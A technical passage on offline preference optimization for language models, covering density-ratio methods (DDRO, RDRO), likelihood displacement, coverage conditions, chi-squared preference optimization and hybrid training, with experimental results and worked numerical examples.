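$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(p_{\hat\theta} - p^+)^2\big]\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{t\,\mu}\Big[\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Breg}}(\theta) + 4C\,\big(t\,\mathcal{R}_N + (1-t)\,\mathcal{R}_M\big)\Big]$$

The factor $1/m_+^2$, which came from the rarest good response and was about $10^{60}$ for responses of 100 tokens, no longer appears. The limit $1/t$ replaces the largest bad-over-good ratio, which was part of the constant $C$ and can be infinite.

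The first improvement is less impressive than it looks, because DDRO's bound doesn't need $m_+$ either. From the definitions of DDRO's ratio $g_\theta$ and the true ratio $g^*$, it follows that

$$|p_\theta - p^+| = (1-t)\,\frac{p_\theta\,p^+}{p_{\text{ref}}}\,|g_\theta - g^*|$$

Higuchi and Suzuki introduce $m_+$ by using $p_{\text{ref}} \ge t\,m_+$. The mixture assumption also gives $p_{\text{ref}} \ge t\,p^+$. Using this second inequality instead cancels $p^+$ and bounds the right side by $\frac{1-t}{t}|g_\theta - g^*|$. The factor in front of DDRO's bound then becomes $2(1-t)^2/(t^2\mu)$, which is $2/\mu$ at $t = 0.5$, compared with $4/\mu$ for RDRO. The bounded target ratio is a real advantage, but $m_+$ disappears mostly because the earlier paper's proof was looser.

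Tiny reference probabilities also affect the bound through its Rademacher complexities, $\mathcal{R}_N$ and $\mathcal{R}_M$. These are complexities of the policy's probabilities, but the loss depends on $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, and converting one into the other multiplies the constant by $1/p_{\text{ref}}$, which is large when $p_{\text{ref}}$ is tiny. One could use the complexity of the ratios instead, but then the policy's own ratios would need a limit, and nothing in the theorem, including its bound on the true ratio, provides one.

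The left side has the same weakness as before, since a policy that never writes a good response still has a squared error near zero. An intermediate step of the proof is more informative. It bounds the squared error of the ratio, averaged over reference responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho - r_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{\mu}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Breg}}(\theta)$$

A policy that never writes a good response has $\rho = 0$ on every good response, so this error is at least 1. If this error is small, the policy has therefore learned something about good responses, even long ones.

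### Experiments with RDRO

Takahashi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same two datasets as DDRO: UF-G, with one labelled response per prompt, and MIX-14K, with a good and a bad one. They set $t$ to the share of good responses in each dataset, 0.39 and 0.5. The table adds RDRO to the earlier comparison of length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, averaged over three random seeds:

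| Win rate (%) | KTO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | RDRO, UF-G | KTO, MIX-14K | DDRO, MIX-14K | RDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

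On UF-G, RDRO had the highest score for every model. Its lead over DDRO ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points and was statistically significant for both Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO were within 0.4 points of each other, and DPO beat both by wide margins on the Qwen models.

The significance tests compare three training runs per method, so they cover the randomness of training but not the choice of test prompts. Differences between methods also depend on the setup. Higuchi and Suzuki found that KTO scored higher than DDRO on AlpacaEval after training on UF-G, whereas DDRO did better than KTO for the Llama models here.

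Takahashi and colleagues suggest that MIX-14K is easier, and that every method does well on it, because each prompt comes with both kinds of response. This is plausible, since with one response per prompt the network has to infer from other prompts what a bad answer to this one would look like. But the two datasets also come from different sources and have different values of $t$. Keeping only one of the two responses to each MIX-14K prompt would be a cleaner test.

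On the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the 8B Llama model scored 70.1% after training on UF-G with RDRO and 61.5% with DDRO. After training on MIX-14K, it scored 69.4% with RDRO and 69.9% with DDRO. Neither dataset is meant to teach this kind of reasoning, so the gap on UF-G may exist because DDRO damaged abilities that RDRO left intact.

Measurements during training fit this explanation. For the 8B Llama model on UF-G, Takahashi and colleagues tracked the gradient norm and the log-ratio $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ on good and bad responses. RDRO's gradients were larger than those of DDRO or KTO, but they did not explode like those of the unpatched DDRO loss. Its log-ratios drifted less than DDRO's, while the separation between good and bad responses kept growing. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stability should mean avoiding exploding gradients and excessive drift, not having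 small gradients. That definition is reasonable, but they adopted it for a method that looks worse by the usual one. The curves also come from one model and one dataset.

Fine-tuning on the good responses alone has the same target, so it would have been a useful baseline. Beating it would show that RDRO benefits from the bad ones.

### How far training can improve on the reference

The bound on the ratio also limits what training can achieve. If $p^+$ is at most $1/t$ times $p_{\text{ref}}$, then a policy that matches $p^+$ produces any given output at most $1/t$ times as often as the reference does. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers contain an elegant solution. With $t = 0.5$, at most 2% of the trained policy's answers can contain one, even if annotators approve of every elegant solution.

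This limit can be understood in terms of repeated sampling. A developer could sample from the good distribution without any training by drawing responses from the reference policy until an annotator approves one, which takes $1/t$ draws on average. If the labels come from comparing two draws, the developer would instead generate two responses and keep the preferred one. RDRO aims to train a policy that does as well in a single draw.

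DPO has no such ceiling, and in the three-response example it pushes response A past the limit even with $\beta = 1$. The extra push can help when $w$ is accurate, but when $w$ is estimated from a few samples, raising it to the tenth power, as DPO does with $\beta = 0.1$, magnifies the errors. The ceiling might partly explain why DPO did better on the Qwen models, but the same ceiling applied to the Llama models, where DPO did worse.

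Yamada and colleagues could choose the mixing share to trade bias against variance. In RDRO the share can't be chosen freely, because the loss is minimized at $p^+$ only if $t$ is the actual share of good responses in the reference policy's output. The ceiling on the ratio is therefore lowest for models that are already good. If annotators approve 80% of a model's responses, no response can become more than 1.25 times as likely. A developer who wants a larger increase has to raise the standard for approval or collect new labels for the improved policy.

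The bias is more serious when the good responses don't come from the reference policy. UltraFeedback, the source of UF-G, dates from 2023, before Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3 existed, so these models did not write its responses. Suppose a stronger model writes a certain good answer with probability $10^{-40}$ and the reference policy writes it with probability $10^{-60}$. Matching $p^+$ would require a ratio of $10^{20}$, but with $t = 0.39$, RDRO stops raising the answer's probability once the ratio reaches 2.56.

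## Outputs that the data or the reference policy do not cover

A good answer that the reference policy almost never writes is one of three kinds of gap that can defeat ratio estimation. The other two are good responses with no counterpart among the bad ones, and responses that appear in neither dataset. Each breaks a different requirement:

| Gap | What ratio estimation needs | What the data leave open |
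|---|---|---|
| Good and bad responses do not overlap | $p^- > 0$ wherever $p^+ > 0$ | How the good responses compare with each other |
| The reference almost never writes some good responses | $p_{\text{ref}} \ge t\,p^+$ | How good the reference's own outputs are |
| Neither dataset contains a response | Samples wherever the policy can put probability | How likely that response should be, and how much probability the others should share |

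Suppose good responses are always A or B and bad ones always C or D. The good-over-bad ratio is infinite for both A and B, so it doesn't determine how DPO should divide probability between them. The relative ratio is $1/t$ for both, so the policy keeps A and B in the same proportion as in the reference policy.

The mixture assumption must be false if the reference policy almost never produces a response that is common in the good data, and more data from the same source won't fix this. For example, suppose a response makes up half of the good data but only 1% of the reference policy's output. With $t = 0.39$, the mixture identity would give it a probability of −0.30 among the bad responses.

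Responses that nobody labeled are the most common gap, because possible responses vastly outnumber those in any dataset.

### A response that nobody compared

Let the reference policy write A, B and C with probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and let annotators compare only A and B, preferring A. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C | A's odds over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
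| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Steady policy | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Displaced policy | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.96 | 9 |

The steady and displaced policies have the same margin, $\beta\log 9$, so their DPO losses are equal for every $\beta$. Yet the displaced policy produces the preferred response less than a fifth as often as the reference did, and 96% of its output is a response that no annotator saw. Any policy of the form $(0.9s,\ 0.1s,\ 1-s)$ has the same DPO loss, and these policies also have equal losses under IPO and every other objective that depends only on the margin.

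Nobody has compared A with C, and the two policies' implicit rewards predict opposite preferences between them. With $\beta = 1$, the steady policy's rewards predict that annotators would prefer A with odds of 1.8:1, while the displaced policy's predict that they would prefer C with odds of 8.9:1.

Pointwise ratio losses break the tie. If A makes up 90% of the good responses and 10% of the bad ones, and $t = 0.5$, the relative ratios of A and B are 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.04, which is the steady policy. More generally, if the labeled responses occur in the same proportions as in the reference's output, these losses leave their total probability unchanged. Fine-tuning on the good responses alone instead leads to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives C no probability. The data contain no evidence about C, so its probability depends on each method's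 assumptions.

### Likelihood displacement

Real training runs often resemble the displaced policy. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

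Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This shift was harmless because most of the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

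A language model represents each token by a vector and scores the token by how well that vector aligns with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose, in a two-dimensional toy example, that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). A step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. Training doesn't reinforce the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, because the subtraction cancels it.

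For longer responses, the internal states along each response also matter. Razin and colleagues combine them in a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. The score is the inner product of these sums minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum, and a high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The theory behind the score assumes very small training steps and treats the internal states as freely adjustable. To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Training on pairs with high scores made the preferred responses less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. Edit distance,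 which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as better, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal to favor the other, and the probability shifted to answers that complied. The refusal rate of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model generated its own training data, so data from other models can't be the cause.

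### Competing explanations

Some displacement follows from the definition of KL divergence. The average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over reference outputs is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\|p_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. If a developer first fine-tunes on the chosen responses until $p_{\text{ref}}$ matches $p^+$, the same average applies to the chosen responses, so their average log-probability must fall once the policy changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

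Chen and colleagues explain displacement by the coupling between the two responses' gradients. Let $\|s_w\|$ and $\|s_l\|$ be the lengths of the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, $c$ the cosine of the angle between them, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ the weights that the loss gives them. If $c$ is positive, a very small step lowers the loser without lowering the winner when

$$c\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

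They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely. If $c = 0.6$ and the loser's gradient is twice as long as the winner's, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3. DPO gives both responses equal weight, so its ratio of 1 is below the band and both become less likely.

The coupling and embedding explanations are compatible, since similar internal states tend to produce aligned gradients. Response length also matters in both. Razin and colleagues found that the dispreferred response is often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores, and the gradient of a longer response sums over more tokens.

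The probability may instead move to a better response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose rewards depend linearly on known features. The data contain only two of them, but that is enough to learn the reward of the third. The published reward weights make the unseen response the worst of the three, so the example works only if they are swapped. The labeled responses then have rewards of 1 and 5.5, and the unseen one has a reward of 10. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the unseen response rises from a third to 98.9%, and both labeled responses become much rarer.

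In a simulation with 100 responses and comparisons among 50 of them, Song and colleagues found that DPO made the best response more likely, even though it was not in the data, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely. They repeated the experiment with 500 responses that had no features in common, so the labels carried no information about the unlabeled half. DPO still moved probability to unlabeled responses, whatever their rewards. This displacement of probability is therefore useful or harmful depending on how well the model generalizes from labeled to unlabeled responses.

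### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Displacement* also occurs outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on a test set, and attributes this to the way developers generate preference datasets. Displacement also persists across epochs. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% with SquareDPO, a loss that pulls a response back toward its reference probability more strongly once its probability has fallen.

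It is harder to measure where the probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that it concentrates on outputs that were already likely under Pythia 410M, while the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fall. This matches the "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland described in 2025. This effect is a particular problem in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

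Some reports define displacement more loosely. *ACPO* (2026) describes displacement in a model that processes images and text, where DPO's implicit reward for the chosen responses rose and then declined to about +2, compared with −25 for the rejected ones. Because +2 is positive, the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference, so the run as a whole had no displacement by the definition of Razin and colleagues.

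### Data written by other models

Labeling always divides a pool of responses into a good part and a bad part. If another model with distribution $q$ generated the pool, then $q = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$, and the mixture assumption holds only if $q$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$. Higuchi and Suzuki say they consider data generated by the reference model, but they trained Pythia and LLaMA models on existing UltraFeedback datasets, not on the models' own responses.

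One can calculate where a pointwise ratio loss leads in that case. The unpatched DDRO loss and the RDRO loss of Takahashi and colleagues both match $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ to $p^+/q$. By Bayes' rule, $p^+/q$ is the probability that annotators approve the response, divided by $t$, so the target is

$$p_\theta(y|x) = p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{t}$$

The loss leads to the reference policy's distribution, reweighted by how likely annotators are to approve each response. Suppose another model writes A, B and C with probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and annotators approve 90%, 10% and 50% of them. The good distribution $p^+$ is then (0.81, 0.09, 0.10), but if the reference policy's probabilities are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the loss leads to (0.36, 0.04, 0.6). The guarantee of convergence to $p^+$ fails, but the resulting policy is still sensible, because it is what one would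 get by keeping only the reference's approved outputs.

The target probabilities added up to 1 here because annotators would approve half of the reference's outputs, the same share as in the data. If they would approve only a quarter, the target probabilities would add up to 0.5, and no policy could match them all. This is likely when a strong model generates the data and a weak one trains on it.

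The KL penalty depends on the source of the data too. The true divergence is the average of $\rho\log\rho$ over reference outputs, with $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$. Higuchi and Suzuki use the mixture assumption to estimate their penalty from the labeled responses (though they leave it out of the gradient in practice). If the labeled data contain only A and B, in equal numbers, averaging $\rho\log\rho$ over them gives these results for the earlier policies:

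| | Steady policy | Displaced policy |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.147 | 0.374 |
| Average of $\rho\log\rho$ over labeled responses | 0.368 | −0.193 |
| Average of $\rho\log\rho - \rho + 1$ over labeled responses | 0.368 | 0.707 |

The displaced policy is further from the reference, but its estimated penalty is lower and even negative, which a true KL divergence never is. The function $\rho\log\rho$ is lowest at $\rho = 0.37$, so minimizing the penalty pushes labeled responses below their reference probability. Adding $1-\rho$, which averages zero over reference outputs, gives the displaced policy the larger penalty. But no average over labeled responses changes when probability moves from one unlabeled response to another.

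DPO has a similar weakness. Song and colleagues point out that offline methods enforce their KL regularization only on the data distribution. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the optimal gap between A and B, but it doesn't limit the probability of C.

### What offline training needs the data to cover

Song and colleagues make this precise with conditions on coverage, which is how well the reference policy's outputs represent those of another policy. They assume that the responses come from the reference policy, that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true rewards are bounded.

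Their strongest condition is global coverage. For every policy that training could return, and for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

If global coverage holds with constant $C$, and the squared error of DPO's implicit reward, averaged over reference outputs, is at most $\varepsilon$, then the policy falls short of the optimal KL-penalized reward by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If global coverage fails, some policy meets the same error bound but has a KL-penalized reward of minus infinity.

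The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy gives nonzero probability to only two of them. If the implicit rewards of those two are both too low by 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities are too low by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third response. With $\beta = 0.03$, the same error leaves 28%. In both cases, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because the third response has zero probability under the reference policy.

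A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinite divergence is an idealization. If the third response had a reference probability of $10^{-40}$, giving it 9.5% would add about 8.5 nats to the divergence, or 0.85 to the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$. The quality of the third response matters more, and it can't be determined from the data. The theorem shows only that a bad policy with accurate implicit rewards exists, not that training would find it.

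RLHF needs a weaker condition because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own outputs. If the policy moved most of its probability to C, the penalty would rise. When the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ then needs to be bounded only for policies within that divergence, and the shortfall is proportional to this smaller bound on the ratio times the square root of the reward model's error.

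The weaker condition can still be demanding. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the allowed divergence is 20 nats. A policy that always writes one response with a reference probability of $e^{-20}$ is within that limit and has a ratio of 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large ratios.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues address that problem by changing the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduces chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), which needs the reference to cover only the policy one wants to compete with, not every policy that training might reach. They measure the coverage of a policy $p$ by

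$$C(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

which is the chi-squared divergence from the reference, up to constants. This quantity limits how much reward errors can grow when the policy moves. The average error on the policy's outputs equals the average of $\rho$ times the error on reference outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most $\sqrt{C(p)}$ times the root-mean-square error on reference outputs.

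The KL divergence is a poor substitute for $C(p)$. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in $10^{12}$ outputs. This adds about 0.2 nats to the KL divergence but 100 million to $C(p)$. A KL penalty barely discourages the change, although the data contain almost no information about that response.

$\chi$PO penalizes both divergences. The best policy under this combined penalty satisfies

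$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(\rho + \log\rho) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

whereas the corresponding formula for DPO has only $\log\rho$. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss like DPO's, with $\rho + \log\rho$ in place of $\log\rho$ and a limit on the size of the margin. The extra term makes large ratios expensive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal ratio can reach about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, under the KL penalty alone. With the chi-squared term added, it can reach only about 11, up to a constant factor.

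The guarantee has four conditions:

- The reference wrote both responses in each pair, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R$.
- The set of policies that training can choose from contains the best policy under the combined penalty.
- For every policy in that set, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than $V$.
- The developer sets $\beta$ to suit the coverage of the comparison policy.

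With $n$ comparisons and a set of $|\Pi|$ policies, the shortfall in expected reward against a comparison policy $p$ is then, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(p)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number of comparisons needed therefore grows in proportion to $C(p)$, or to its square if the developer doesn't know $C(p)$ when setting $\beta$.

This result fits well with ratio estimation because, if the mixture assumption holds, $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ never exceeds $1/t$, so $C(p^+)$ is at most $1/t$. With $t = 0.5$, competing with the good distribution requires a coverage coefficient of at most 2. But the first condition excludes data written by other models.

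Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. One is safe, with a reward of 0.5. Two are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the model can't tell which is which without data. The last is common and has a reward of 0. With ten comparisons, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the data contain neither rare response. Suppose that happens and the model guesses wrong. For $\beta = 0.1$, their formulas give these probabilities:

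| | True reward | Reference | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare response, overrated | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Rare response, underrated | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Common response | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| Expected true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO makes every response in the data less likely, which is the harmful form of likelihood displacement. $\chi$PO starts from the same wrong guess but makes the safe response more likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, which means giving less credit to an estimated reward where the data do little to support it.

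In this small example, DPO does better with a larger $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.55$ its expected reward is 0.34, almost as high as $\chi$PO's. The advantage of $\chi$PO grows with the amount of data, and Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which DPO does badly for every $\beta$.

$\chi$PO doesn't determine the probability of unlabeled responses either. It does break the tie between the steady and displaced policies, whose margins are now 3.80 and 2.36 before multiplication by $\beta$. But the policy (0.036, 0.001, 0.963) has the same margin as the steady policy and is just as displaced as the other one. The guarantee depends on limits on the set of policies, which a neural network trained on finite data may not satisfy.

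### Protecting the winner

Adding a fine-tuning term that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses is a direct way to prevent displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in that likelihood. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. This filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement instead of counteracting their effect, but it also discards most of the data.

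Adding a likelihood term still doesn't supply the missing information. In the example with A, B and C, the DPO loss is the same for every policy that gives them probabilities $(0.9s,\ 0.1s,\ 1-s)$, whatever the value of $s$. Even a small likelihood term on the chosen responses therefore pushes $s$ to 1, which gives C zero probability. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a likelihood term on reference outputs can't match the coverage guarantee of $\chi$PO in general. Earlier guarantees for that combination assumed that mixing any two policies in the set gives another policy in the set, which isn't true of neural networks of a fixed size.

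Chen and colleagues adjust the gradients instead. Their reward calibration, the rescaling that raised DDRO's score on Mistral 7B, keeps $d_w/d_l$ near the middle of the disentanglement band. In the numerical example above, it would double the winner's weight relative to the loser's, so the winner's probability would rise while the loser's kept falling.

In their experiments, calibration mostly prevented damage. On Mistral 7B, it also returned DPO's average benchmark score to about the baseline model's level and left SimPO's unchanged. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points. DDRO has separate terms for good and bad responses, but these were not enough to prevent displacement, since it also left the band on Pythia 2.8B. Calibration also has a theoretical drawback, because unequal weights on the winner and loser shift the point where the pushes balance. The calibrated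 policy therefore generally no longer matches the density ratio that the original loss estimates.

It is unclear how much these changes to the loss improve a model overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Preventing displacement matters most where unlabeled responses are likely to be bad, as in refusals and mathematics.

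### Sampling from the policy during training

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons with the DPO loss but measures the KL penalty on new outputs from the current policy. These outputs show what the policy has started to write, and they need no labels. In the example, among all policies that make A nine times as likely as B, the true KL divergence is lowest at about (0.28, 0.03, 0.68), so the displaced policy receives a larger penalty.

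They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| | DPO win rate (%) | HyPO win rate (%) | DPO, KL from reference | HyPO, KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO achieved a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still scored below online RLHF on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

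Keeping the policy near the reference is a cautious default, but only labels can show whether C is better than A. Annotators could also label new samples. If the displaced policy wrote C 96% of the time, comparing a few new samples with A would be enough to show which is better. Pan and colleagues' version of DPO gets part of this benefit without annotators. It keeps replacing the rejected responses with new samples, so it treats whatever the policy overproduces as rejected. This is a mistake if the new responses are better than the chosen ones.

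The timing of the samples matters too. In the refusal experiment, the model wrote its own data, but only once, before training. Sampling again during training would have produced many of the new compliant answers, and the judge model would have labeled them as worse than refusals. Training on those labels should have reversed the decline, although Razin and colleagues didn't test it.

The developer can also restore the mixture assumption by making the current policy the new reference and having annotators label its outputs. But the share of good responses changes as the policy improves, so $t$ has to be estimated again in every round.

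## Wrong assumptions about the share of good outputs

The mixture assumption defines $t$ as the share of good responses among the reference policy's own outputs, and requires one value to be correct for every prompt. Developers usually estimate $t$ by counting labels. Takahashi and colleagues did this to get 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, but neither figure measures the outputs of the models they trained.

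In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) took answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and counted only those with a helpfulness score of 5 as good. UF-G appears to follow their method. If so, 0.39 is the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that scored 5. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters would probably score 5 less often, and a lower threshold would raise the share for every model. In MIX-14K, the share is 0.5 because each prompt contributes one good and one bad response by design, so it doesn't describe any model.

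The share of good labels in a dataset can differ from the share of good responses in the reference policy's outputs, and both can differ from the share for a single prompt, $t(x)$. The mixture assumption holds exactly only if $t$ equals $t(x)$ for every prompt.

### How comparisons determine the share

With comparisons, the share can be known in advance. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses to a prompt independently and an annotator picks the better one. Response $a$ can be either of the two, so the distributions of winners and losers are

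$$p^+(a) = 2\,p_{\text{ref}}(a)\sum_b p_{\text{ref}}(b)\,P(a \succ b), \qquad p^-(a) = 2\,p_{\text{ref}}(a)\sum_b p_{\text{ref}}(b)\,P(b \succ a)$$

One of the two responses must win, so $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ a)$ add up to 1. Adding the two equations gives $p^+ + p^- = 2p_{\text{ref}}$, which is the mixture assumption with $t = 1/2$. The result holds for both easy and hard prompts, even if the preferences are cyclic. It fails if annotators skip ties, because the skipped responses appear in neither group.

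The drawback is that "good" becomes relative. If 90% of a model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, half of the answers still lose their comparisons, so at least 40% of all answers are acceptable but labeled bad.

Other ways of choosing pairs give other values of $t$. Suppose the reference policy had written all four responses to each prompt in the version of UltraFeedback that pairs the best of the four with a random one of the rest. A random output would then be the best of its group a quarter of the time and one of the others three quarters of the time, so

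$$p_{\text{ref}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,p^+ + \tfrac{3}{4}\,p^-$$

Half of the labels are good, but the correct $t$ is 0.25. A developer who set $t$ by counting labels would get 0.5.

### Class-prior shift

A class-prior shift is a change in the share of good responses that leaves $p^+$ and $p^-$ as they were. A classifier's log-odds equal $\log w$ plus $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, and only the second term changes. The standard correction therefore adds a constant to the log-odds of every response:

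$$\log\frac{t_{\text{new}}}{1-t_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{t_{\text{old}}}{1-t_{\text{old}}}$$

For example, a perfect classifier for balanced data assigns a probability of 0.857 that a response with $w = 6$ is good. In a pool where only 10% of responses are good, a correction of $-2.2$ to the log-odds lowers that probability to 0.4.

This correction no longer works after preference training, because training changes how often the policy produces each response. In the three-response example with $t = 0.5$, annotators approve A 86% of the time, B 50% and C 14%. If training moves the policy from (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) to the good distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the share of good outputs rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The standard correction would add 0.75 to all log-odds, which would raise the predicted approval rate for B to 68%. Annotators would still approve B 50% of the time, because its text has not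 changed.

The new policy has its own $p^+$ and $p^-$, and the good-over-bad ratio of every response is lower by a factor of 2.1, which exactly offsets the higher share of good outputs. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labels for a given input don't, so the classifier's probabilities need no correction. But the old values of $t$ and $w$ no longer describe the policy's outputs.

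### Offsets that cancel only in pairs

A constant that depends only on the prompt, such as $\log\frac{t(x)}{1-t(x)}$, cancels in DPO, as $Z(x)$ does. A pointwise loss scores each response alone, so the constant remains in the loss.

Suppose we train the implicit reward as a classifier, with equal weight on good and bad examples for each prompt. Ideally its log-odds would equal $\log w$. But the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the implicit reward can match $\log w$ only up to a constant:

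$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \log w(y|x) - \beta\log \sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,w(y'|x)^{1/\beta}$$

The classifier therefore has to subtract an offset equal to the last term, including its minus sign. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the sum is 2.458 and the offset is $-0.90$. With this offset, the pointwise loss gives the same policy as DPO, (0.854, 0.122, 0.024). Without it, the policy that minimizes the loss is about (0.72, 0.23, 0.05).

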